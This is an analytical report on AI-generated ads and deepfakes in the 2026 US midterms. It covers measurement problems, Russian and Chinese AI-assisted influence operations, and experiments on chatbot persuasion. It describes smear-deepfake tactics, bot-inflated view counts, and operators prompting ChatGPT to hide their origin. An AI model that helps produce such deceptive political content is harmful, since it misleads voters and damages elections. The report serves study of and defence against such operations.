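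In one of his own commercials, Talarico walked among television sets playing the Republican attacks (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). AI-generated ads in Texas surely cost more than $1 million altogether, but it is unclear what share of the $297 million went to them. Without that figure, nobody can say how much AI advertising the state's voters resisted.

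Most of the money on Paxton's side came from outside groups. Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026 ads* (2026), which compiles campaign finance reports, put outside spending against Talarico at $221.5 million by mid-October. Outside groups spent another $95.3 million supporting Paxton, whose own campaign had raised only $22.3 million. Talarico's campaign had raised $146.3 million, and outside groups had spent $139.2 million to help him. Concluding from Talarico's victory that AI-generated ads don't work would therefore mean concluding the same about a few hundred million dollars' worth of other advertising.

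Ads that first ran after early voting ended had especially little chance of changing the winner. Talarico's early votes alone outnumbered all of Paxton's votes, according to ABC News' *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026), so Talarico received fewer than about 1.2 million votes on election day. Such an ad would have had to persuade at least half of those election-day voters to switch to Paxton.

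#### Talarico compared with other Texas Democrats

Texans voted for several other offices on the same day, and the results of those races give a rough idea of how a Democrat would have done without being targeted by these deepfakes.

| Texas race, November 2026 | Democratic votes (millions) | Republican votes (millions) | Democratic lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 5.45 | 4.25 | 12.1 |
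| Attorney general | 5.14 | 4.50 | 6.4 |
| Lieutenant governor | 5.09 | 4.49 | 6.1 |
| US House, all districts | 5.15 | 4.59 | 5.7 |

Talarico's lead was about 6 points larger than those of the other Democrats, so it is hard to believe that the AI-generated ads did him enormous damage. If they had cut his lead by 10 points, he would have won by 22 without them, in a state where the rest of his party won by 6.

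The table is much less useful for smaller effects. Paxton was a weak candidate before any of the deepfakes appeared, so the 6-point gap isn't good evidence of a backlash against them. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him. Polls early in the primary campaign showed him doing worse against Democrats than John Cornyn, the senator he wanted to replace. In *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, Radcliffe (2026) attributed the result partly to moderate and college-educated Republicans uneasy about Paxton's scandals, and partly to Talarico's appeal to churchgoers.

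Those reasons could account for a gap of 5 or 7 points as easily as 6. The AI-generated ads might have gained Paxton a point if the other reasons account for 7, or lost him a point if they account for 5. Nobody can estimate the effect of a scandal precisely enough to tell whether the ads helped or hurt him.

### Los Angeles and North Carolina

In Los Angeles, the best-known videos portrayed a candidate as a hero. On May 5, the filmmaker Charles Curran posted an AI-generated video of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, rescuing the city from its mayor, Karen Bass, who wears the Joker's face paint. The video had well over five million views by early November, according to *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026). Pratt lost in the primary about a month after the video appeared, and the top two candidates, Bass and the city councilmember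 Nithya Raman, advanced to the general election.

People outside the campaign made most of these videos, but Washington Monthly identified one that appeared to come from Pratt's campaign and was made to look like an attack on him by Bass. The video had no disclaimer, though Pratt put one in a reply to his own post.

The magazine concluded that AI videos "did not give Pratt a boost, just the opposite." It based this on comparing him with Rick Caruso, a billionaire Republican who ran for mayor in 2022 and was strong in the same wealthy parts of the city. Caruso got 36% in his primary, while Pratt had 26% with some ballots still uncounted.

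That comparison is weak. It assumes that Pratt would have matched Caruso if nobody had made the videos, even though the two men differed in money and experience and ran in different years. Without the videos, Pratt might have been much less well known. If he would otherwise have won 20%, his 26% would be a gain of 6 points instead of a loss of 10. The magazine did warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from one mayoral campaign.

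The figure of five million views also overstates how many Los Angeles voters saw the clip, because it can include repeat views and people who can't vote in the city. FiftyPlusOne suspected that such videos mainly attract online influencers who already like the candidate. That attention may bring in donations and followers, but not necessarily votes in Los Angeles.

In North Carolina, Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, ran a more conventional AI-generated ad, "Bonkers Bichler", against his Democratic opponent, the yoga teacher Jessica Bichler. It showed her grinning with her body tied in knots. She beat him 53% to 47%, Wright reported.

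The knotted yoga teacher was obviously not real footage, and the ad carried a disclaimer that AI had made the "silly video clips." The case therefore involves ridicule and provides no evidence about deepfakes that deceive people. But an ad could plausibly have changed the result. Lee would have been re-elected if just over 3% of the voters had switched, and ads have larger effects when voters know little about the candidates, as is often the case in state legislative races.

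Wright took the results as a sign that the ads "clearly didn't resonate." In Lee's case, the ad might have done nothing, reduced an eight-point defeat to six, or lost him a seat he would otherwise have held. Telling which happened would require a good estimate of how Lee would have done without the ad. His earlier results wouldn't provide one, because so many Republicans lost ground in 2026.

Wright's Oregon example is even weaker. In May, Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running for Representative Janelle Bynum's congressional seat, posted an AI-generated video of Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek chasing children near a Satanic altar. Both women won re-election, but Kotek was not Lockwood's opponent.

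### Winners who had AI-generated ads on their side

Paxton had already used AI in the Republican primary. In February he posted an ad in which a synthetic Cornyn dances with Jasmine Crockett, then a Democratic candidate for the same Senate seat. The ad had a disclaimer at the end, and the dancers' unnatural movements made it recognizable as AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Paxton beat Cornyn in the May runoff with 63.8% of the vote. Cornyn was the first sitting senator from Texas since 1970 to lose his party's nomination.

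Paxton, who used AI ads, won the Republican runoff in May and lost the general election in November. Other factors may well have decided both contests, so the results don't show whether the ads worked. President Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the runoff, and his endorsement matters a great deal to Republican primary voters but less to the general electorate.

Cornyn and Crockett also used AI, and both lost. But Crockett's use was very different from Paxton's. According to Axios, she used AI to enlarge the crowd in one ad and posted an AI video of herself, Trump and others as babies. Her loss to Talarico in the Democratic primary is therefore very little evidence about whether a deepfake of an opponent works.

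In the Republican primary for Kentucky's 4th congressional district, both sides used AI heavily. One ad showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ads supporting Massie showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

When both sides run AI-generated ads, one side using them wins and the other loses, whatever effect the ads have. Gallrein could have won because of one very effective ad, but he also could have won if the ads had no effect or if they moved many voters in both directions and roughly cancelled out.

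### Why a tally of wins and losses misleads

Suppose the parties fought 100 close races and Republicans lost 70 of them. According to Wright's figures for the whole campaign, Republicans and their allies sponsored 82% of the AI-generated ads and Democrats sponsored 13%. If those ads were spread evenly across the 100 races and changed no votes, about 65% of them would still have been on the losing side, because Republicans sponsored most of the ads and lost most of the races.

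Now suppose every ad worked and added half a point to its sponsor's margin. Only races the sponsor would otherwise have lost by less than half a point would have ended differently. Few races in any election are that close, so the tally would be almost the same.

A fairer test would compare Republicans who used AI with Republicans in similar races who didn't. But candidates and parties choose where to use AI, and their reasons affect the result too. For example, candidates with less money have more to gain from a video that costs little to make and nothing to post on X. If they use AI more than other candidates do, AI users will lose more often even when the videos help them.

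Outside groups and national parties, by contrast, usually spend on races they think are close and leave when a race looks lost. In late October, pro-Republican spending fell so far in two Senate races that Democrats had 93% of the ad spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, said the battleground was moving into "redder territory."

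If a party gives up on a state and then loses it, a careless comparison will make the lack of ads look like the cause. If the party runs many ads in another state because it is in unexpected trouble there, the same comparison will make the ads look useless or even harmful. These errors run in opposite directions, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that the true effect is somewhat larger than it looks.

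Republicans also bought more ads overall. They outspent Democrats by more than $400 million, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026), which says they had a major financial edge "in every race that mattered." That edge can't have lasted everywhere, because in the second half of October Democrats had about 58% of the ad spending in Kansas, a state they won, and 59% in Iowa. But over the whole campaign, Republicans lost with more advertising than their opponents, and most of it was apparently made without AI, so it would be odd to blame only the AI-generated ads.

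Other memorable ads attracted the same kind of blame. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad in which his opponent Amy Acton's estranged mother called Acton a liar. The political scientist Michael Traugott predicted that the ad would "cost him the election" (McFall, 2026, *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*). Ramaswamy lost by about 8 points.

McFall may have been right. But Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had carried by 16 points two years earlier, and every statewide office on the ballot in Texas. McFall himself also lists candidates Trump had promoted, scandals, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons. When a party loses almost everywhere, its most notorious ad in each race will look like a mistake even if it had no effect.

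### Polls before and after an ad

Comparing polls of one race before and after an ad avoids comparing one candidate with another. But polls are too imprecise, and too much else happens between them, for the change to show the ad's effect.

The change in support between two separate polls of 1,000 people has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points, the same as the difference between two groups of that size in an experiment. Averaging ten such polls from before the ad and ten from after it narrows the margin to 1.4 points. The smallest detectable effect is then about 2 points, so a one-point effect on support would usually go undetected.

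The timing of the Texas ads also makes their effect harder to measure with this method. Citizens for Sanity began its June campaign two weeks after Paxton won the runoff. Some of Cornyn's supporters were presumably coming round to Paxton then, which would have raised his support even if nobody had seen the deepfakes. Paxton's own video appeared around Labor Day, just as the heavy autumn advertising began.

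Talarico kept a narrow lead in the polls throughout the campaign, with no obvious collapse after either set of ads, which is some evidence against a very large effect. But he won by 12 points, much more than the polls had suggested. Comparing polls from before and after the ads can still work, because the error cancels out if it was the same both times. If the error changed by a couple of points between polls, however, that change would be larger than the effect of most ads.

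Interviewing the same people twice would remove much of the sampling noise. It would also let researchers ask who had seen the ad, but people who remember it are likely to be more interested in politics and perhaps already angry at one of the candidates. Neither improvement would separate the effect of the June ads from the effect of the primary ending.

### A comparison that could measure the effect

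A better design would add to the county-border method by using the fact that Texans voted for several offices at once. Researchers would pair neighbouring counties in different television markets. In each county, they would subtract the Democratic attorney general candidate's vote share from Talarico's. This would remove whatever helped or hurt all Democrats in that county, such as anger at Trump. Statewide, the difference was 2.7 points.

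In simplified form, the model would be

D = βX + γZ + (pair effect) + error

where D is that difference between the two Democrats' shares. X is the number of times AI-generated ads against Talarico aired in the county's market, in hundreds. Z is the Republican advantage in all other Senate airings, also in hundreds. The pair effect absorbs anything that made both neighbouring counties unusually keen on Talarico, or unusually cool towards him.

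Suppose Talarico ran 2.9 points ahead of the other Democrat in one county and 2.5 points ahead in the county next to it. Suppose the second county's market had 1,000 more airings of AI-generated ads and was otherwise the same. Those airings would seem to have narrowed the gap by 0.4 points, so β would be −0.04. One pair proves nothing, because neighbouring counties differ for many reasons, but the average over many pairs could be useful.

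β measures how 100 airings of an AI-generated ad affected Talarico, and γ measures the same for ordinary ads. Subtracting γ from β shows whether the AI-generated ads did better or worse than the ordinary ones, but not whether AI was the reason, because the AI-generated ads might also have had different messages.

To run this analysis, researchers would need a list of the AI-generated ads, the number of times each one aired in each market, and county results for both offices. The Wesleyan Media Project already has such a list. The hard part is accounting for ads that nobody has recognised as AI-generated. If many of them are in Z, the two groups of ads will look more alike than they were.

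The design also depends on Senate ads having little effect on the race for attorney general, which fits what Sides and colleagues found for other offices. It would work only for television, because Facebook ads and posts on X don't follow the boundaries of television markets. The study would therefore miss Paxton's video on X and much of the Citizens for Sanity campaign.

Even with perfect records, Texas alone would probably provide too little data to detect an effect as small as that of ordinary Senate ads. Suppose there are 100 usable pairs of neighbouring counties, the number of AI-generated airings typically differs by 300 within a pair, and unexplained differences between neighbours are about 2 points. The standard error of β is then 2 / (3 × √100), or about 0.067 points per 100 airings, and the smallest detectable effect is 0.19 points per 100 airings. That is five times the 0.038 points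 that Sides and colleagues estimated for ordinary Senate ads.

Detecting an effect of ordinary size would take about 2,400 pairs, so researchers would have to pool data from many states and probably several elections. A study of Texas could show whether AI-generated ads were several times as effective as ordinary ones, but it would be unlikely to detect their effect if they worked only as well as ordinary ads.

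## Foreign influence operations that used AI

A Russian deepfake also targeted James Talarico. Counts of AI-generated ads exclude it because it spread through posts on X, which ad trackers don't cover. Most influence operations spread through posts like these, so the $187 million total doesn't measure their size, and researchers have to rely on view counts, shares and account behaviour.

US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of these operations about two weeks before the vote. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, described it to reporters on October 21. They said Russia was trying to damage the Democrats and voters' confidence, while China, Iran and North Korea ran efforts of their own (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).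 No country seemed to be trying to hack voting systems or change votes.

Himes and Warner belong to the party Russia was attacking, so they had a political reason to stress the threat. But the agencies behind the assessment answer to a Republican president. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence who also described Russia as the most aggressive of these countries.

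Researchers and AI companies have described five operations from 2026 in some detail. Two Russian networks, which researchers call Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, attacked midterm candidates directly. The other three operations concerned American or international politics more broadly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed two Chinese campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) and a Russian one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026).

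| Operation | Country | Who attributed it | What the operators made with AI | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | Russia | Clemson University, Graphika, Alethea | Videos with false accusations against candidates | More than 1.3 million views for one post |
| Matryoshka | Russia | Antibot4Navalny | Fake celebrity endorsements | Up to 200,000 views per post in an hour, inflated by bots |
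| "Data Center Bandwagon" | China | OpenAI | Comments, comic strips, computer code | Little genuine engagement |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | OpenAI | Comments, political cartoons | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | OpenAI | Social media posts, replies, logos | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |

### How a false accusation against Talarico spread

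On October 20, an X account posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former pupil falsely accused Talarico, who used to be a teacher, of sexual assault. Early voting in Texas had opened the day before, according to *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), from the activist news site YAC News.

Whoever made the videos used true details to support a false accusation. Talarico had taught at the school named in the post, and the man in the videos appeared under the name of a real former pupil. The former pupil told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page.

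An AI detector scored both videos above 99% for being AI-generated. The former pupil's denial is better evidence, because detectors make mistakes. The videos also had lip movements that didn't match the sound and a strangely motionless background. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, said that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. It is unclear whether the operators did that here or generated the whole scene.

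NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. The account that posted them was about a month old and had few followers. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other users began pasting those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One of the two videos reached about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats.

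By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts. This was fast for content moderation, but the video had already drawn most of a million views. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that a week after the first post, the Associated Press could still find copies of this and a similar video, some with hundreds of shares.

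The operation needed AI only at the start. Fifteen bots can't supply a large human audience, so most people who saw the post probably saw it through the three big accounts. Linvill told NPR that Russian operators increasingly pay influencers who know what their followers want to hear. One of the three accounts had advertised for paid partnerships, but that doesn't prove anyone paid it for this post.

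#### The evidence that Russia was responsible

Linvill made the attribution partly because the large accounts that shared the videos had spread earlier material from Storm-1516. Researchers have linked this network to Russian military intelligence, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The accusations also resemble those in fraudulent videos that the network posted in October 2024 about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 with "high confidence", according to YAC News.

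The attribution is probably right, but neither kind of evidence is conclusive. An imitator could copy the formula of the Walz videos, and an influencer who sells posts could have several clients. Payment records or the operators' own login data would be stronger evidence, but outside researchers rarely see those. Several groups reached the same conclusion, which supports the attribution, though they presumably examined many of the same public posts. The Russian embassy did not respond to the Associated Press, and has previously denied interfering in American elections.

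Linvill thought the same network had probably made a video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. The video imitated a newscast, used photographs of Brown's former staff and attributed invented claims to a woman who had once been his intern. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, told the Associated Press that it was a "fairly low-tech fake". Talarico's former pupil called the video that used his name "very bad AI".

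The Talarico video reached a large audience anyway. This fits an experiment by Barari and colleagues in which text and audio deceived people about as often as deepfakes did. A story that depends on a plausible accusation may not need perfect footage. The network had run nearly the same smear two years earlier. So far, AI seems to have made an old Russian tactic easier to repeat, with little sign that it made it more persuasive.

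### Celebrity deepfakes with fake audiences

Matryoshka relied on quantity. In September, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos in which Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and other celebrities seemed to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles. The videos appeared on X over two days, in at least eight posts of two videos each. All carried the CNN logo, and most followed one script, in which the celebrity had "learned something" about the Democrats and could no longer vote for them.

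*Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used real footage of the celebrities and manipulated the sound. This is easier than creating a whole person, and viewers still see a real face they can recognise. Some of the September clips also attacked individual candidates, such as Roy Cooper, the Democrat running for the Senate in North Carolina. By mid-October, Bloomberg had reported "scores" of other clips with false allegations against Democratic candidates, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

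Antibot4Navalny, a volunteer project that tracks pro-Russian bots, traced the videos to accounts it already knew to be part of Matryoshka. Meduza credited US intelligence with this finding in its headline, but the finding came from Antibot4Navalny. Himes and Warner described a broader Russian campaign that used AI.

The posts' high view counts may have come from bots that loaded each post and left. According to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, a clip could gain as many as 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining them, and hardly anyone liked or reposted it. A post that people enjoy usually keeps gaining views for a day or more as they share it, and some of them like it.

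If bots generated 99% of a clip's 200,000 views, the other 2,000 would come from people scattered across every country where X is used. Perhaps a few dozen would come from voters in any one state with a close Senate race. Sixteen such videos, or even a hundred, would have reached fewer Americans than one modest local television ad.

Operators may inflate view counts to get X's recommendation system to show the clip to real users, or to impress whoever pays for the operation. News reports that repeat the raw counts help them impress their funders. Real likes are a useful check here only because the operators apparently didn't fake them. If they start buying likes too, outsiders will find it much harder to tell a failed post from a successful one.

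### What operators asked ChatGPT to do

Unlike researchers on X, AI companies can see the operators' instructions. The operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. The comments blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the operators posted them beside links to real news stories. They also requested comic strips and code for handling logins on several platforms. One operator uploaded a work report about how to build believable accounts. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

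The people behind the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts used AI to produce comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy. They asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for help with what looked like police work, such as assessing the risk of protests. OpenAI thought they were probably serving the Chinese state but couldn't identify which institution.

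OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. Part of the second network had also attacked the company. But OpenAI reported that both campaigns failed, which goes against its interest in making the threat look large. It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads, because the campaign stayed on one platform and showed no sign of catching on elsewhere. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators posted on several platforms, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond their own activity. It also acknowledged that public concerns about energy prices were real and predated the campaign.

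The Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in August was far more elaborate. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to remove any linguistic signs of their origin. ChatGPT supplied posts and replies about the institute, but most of the website's content came from elsewhere. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from other people's published work, and some carried the wrong author's name.

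An article on the site helped to expose the operation's origins by mistakenly calling Germany's "traffic light" coalition, named for its parties' colours, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer would be unlikely to use it. Good AI translation removes clues like this, so as operators use it more, investigators will have to rely more on account records.

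The institute's official accounts had few subscribers. Related Telegram channels did better, and one of them posed as an American outlet. OpenAI put the whole operation at the low end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. The scale measures spread, so even a rating in the highest category wouldn't show how many people had changed their minds.

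OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages of the work. A company that bans them from its own model may therefore interrupt only one stage, and only for a while.

### From views to votes

An operation's output is the number of posts it makes, its reach is how many people see them, and its effect is how they change what those people think or do. Most of the published figures on the 2026 operations measure output or give a rough measure of reach. Large output with few genuine readers is weak evidence of influence, and in Matryoshka's case it is closer to evidence of failure.

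The Talarico video is harder to assess because some of its audience was probably real. Meduza reported that one post passed 1.3 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the figure can include repeat viewings, bots and people outside Texas. If the views nevertheless came from 1.3 million different people, and a tenth of them were going to vote in Texas, the video would have reached 130,000 Texas voters. If it persuaded 2% of those voters to switch from Talarico to Ken Paxton, Talarico would have lost 2,600 votes and his lead would have shrunk by 5,200.

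His lead was nearly 1.2 million votes, so about 600,000 people would have had to switch to cancel it. Nearly half of all those views would have had to come from different Texans who changed their vote because of the video, which is implausible. The video didn't decide the race, but a loss of a few thousand votes wouldn't be noticeable in the result and could matter in a much closer contest.

A switching rate of 2% is a guess, and it may be far too high, because most people who follow accounts that spread attacks on Democrats probably weren't planning to vote for one. Linvill told NPR that it is hard to persuade anyone of anything, and that these operations mostly reinforce what people already believe.

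#### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best attempt to connect exposure with votes concerns the 2016 election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans online, ran thousands of accounts on Twitter (now X). In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 Americans who had answered several surveys during the campaign and shared their Twitter account names. They used the list of accounts each person followed to work out which Russian posts could have appeared in that person's feed.

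Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans saw far more of these posts than other people. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant had roughly four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. If exposure was just as concentrated in that month, the other 99% of users averaged about one Russian post each a day.

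Eady and colleagues then compared people with more and less exposure, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. Many of the heavily exposed people already favoured Donald Trump, which would tend to make the posts look more persuasive than they were. The researchers took earlier opinions into account and still found no link, so a large effect on Twitter users is hard to believe.

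It is still a null result from an observational study. One percent of the 1,500 people surveyed is only 15, too few to measure a modest effect on the people who saw most of the material. The researchers knew which posts were available to each user but not which ones the user read. They studied only Twitter, although the Internet Research Agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. They also didn't examine Russia's theft and release of Democratic emails, which dominated the news for weeks and might have had a much larger effect than the fake accounts.

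The Internet Research Agency's accounts built up followers over months, while in 2026 Storm-1516 reached the audiences of established influencers for a day or two at a time. That could spread exposure over more people, but those people were not necessarily easier to persuade. Nobody has yet linked survey responses to exposure for the 2026 videos, as Eady and colleagues did for 2016.

### Where an effect could go unnoticed

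Public posts on X are the easiest part of an operation to study. When someone forwards a false video to a family group on WhatsApp or WeChat, outsiders can't see how many people viewed it or whether they believed it. A message from a relative may also be more convincing than one from a stranger.

Operations in languages other than English get less attention from American journalists and fact-checkers. Part of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign targeted Chinese speakers living abroad. Its operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and encouraged a former Chinese police officer in the country to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI considered this a new tactic. It found the campaign because the operators used ChatGPT, so a similar campaign that used other tools could have gone on for much longer.

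Influence operations are also hard to detect in small races. Suppose 40,000 people vote in a state legislative district and 5,000 of them see a false story about one candidate. If 1% of those 5,000 switch to the other candidate, the gap between the two changes by 100 votes, or 0.25 percentage points. Five thousand views is very few on X, so researchers who look for posts with large audiences would probably miss the story. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, but the usual methods would be poor at detecting it.

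Researchers also detect operators more easily when they already know them. Linvill recognised the accounts that shared the Talarico video because they had shared Storm-1516's work before, and Antibot4Navalny had a list of Matryoshka accounts. A new group with new accounts and no familiar style would be much harder to spot. Operators can also keep AI companies from seeing their instructions by running a downloadable model on their own computers. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for such operations emphasises running models this way.

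Drozdiak reported concern that foreign governments could fill the web with material designed to influence AI chatbots' answers. Someone who asked a chatbot about a candidate might then be given a Russian claim without seeing a Russian post, and counts of views or shares would not include that person.

#### Cuts to government monitoring

The US government did less public work to detect these operations than it had in 2024. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, suspended staff who had worked on disinformation. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center,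 which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

It is unclear how much of that capacity had returned by the midterms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reported in October 2026 that the administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that states and technology companies said they were getting less federal help.

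The classified assessment shows that the intelligence agencies were still watching for foreign influence operations. Himes and Warner said their access had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But the agencies seem to be telling the public less. In October 2024, about a day after a fake video of ballots being torn up began to spread, CISA and two other agencies publicly blamed Russia for it. Two years later, CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos of Talarico and Brown. University researchers and private companies made the public attributions instead.

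The number of known operations is therefore a poor measure of how many there were. If researchers exposed fewer in 2026 than in 2024, Russia may have been less active or researchers may have searched less. Several groups found the Talarico video, but researchers cannot use that overlap to estimate the total, because a smear with hundreds of thousands of views is the easiest kind to find.

### Whether the foreign operations mattered

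This evidence fits CNA's conclusion that foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms, but does not prove that it didn't. The known operations had small or doubtful audiences, and the best-documented victim won easily. The experts CNA consulted worried more about divisions and trust.

Some specialists were more alarmed before the vote, but mostly about foreign capabilities. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the country's election security could keep up with them as they grew. That doubt could be justified even if no foreign video changed a vote in 2026. Warner similarly told Drozdiak that AI could help foreign operators plan campaigns and choose their audiences. The article added that it was unclear whether anyone was yet using AI this way against the midterms.

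Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, more directly challenged the idea that such operations do little. She told NPR that posts in the last days before an election are meant to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid, more than to change their views. A video could affect turnout without changing anyone's preferred candidate, and a study that measured only opinions would not detect that effect.

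Experiments on ordinary ads give some reason to doubt that the video kept voters at home. In the 2020 Acronym experiment, hundreds of digital ads per person changed average turnout by less than a third of a percentage point in either direction. But those ads ran for eight months and lacked the shock of a fabricated sexual assault, so they may not predict the effect of one such video two weeks before an election. Public records would show which Texans voted, but only X and the other platforms that carried the video have data on who saw it. Researchers would need both to find out whether it kept anyone at home.

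## Experiments in which chatbots talk to voters

In experiments, a conversation with an AI chatbot often changes people's opinions far more than ads seem to change votes. Two differences explain most of the gap between these results and the evidence that AI-generated ads moved few voters in 2026. Chatbots have their largest effects on opinions about policies, which people change more easily than opinions about candidates. Researchers also pay participants to have conversations that few voters would have otherwise.

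### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

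| Persuader | Number of people | Gain in agreement over control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even after the coaching tool had let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The debaters included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

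In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group on average, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave 7 pence more.

The conversations were typed, which suited the AI better than the canvassers, who normally speak to people and might do better face to face. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An effect on new donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Most of the effect of a conversation in January would probably be gone by November.

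### Why candidates are harder than policies

Chatbots have smaller effects on support for famous candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot.

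The 3.9-point shift is a change in average support on this scale, not the share of people who changed their vote. If 0 meant complete support for Trump and 100 complete support for Harris, every Trump supporter could move from 10 to 14, raising their average by 4 points, and still vote for Trump. Vargiu and Nai contrast the chatbot results with ads, which they think change vote choice by less than one percentage point, but the two numbers measure different things. The chatbots may well be more persuasive than ads, though by less than the contrast suggests.

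Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and found an effect of more than 10 points. Like ads, chatbots seem more persuasive when voters have no party label to rely on.

In another study, Hackenburg and a different team had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with AI. The most persuasive version of the AI shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed with its position.

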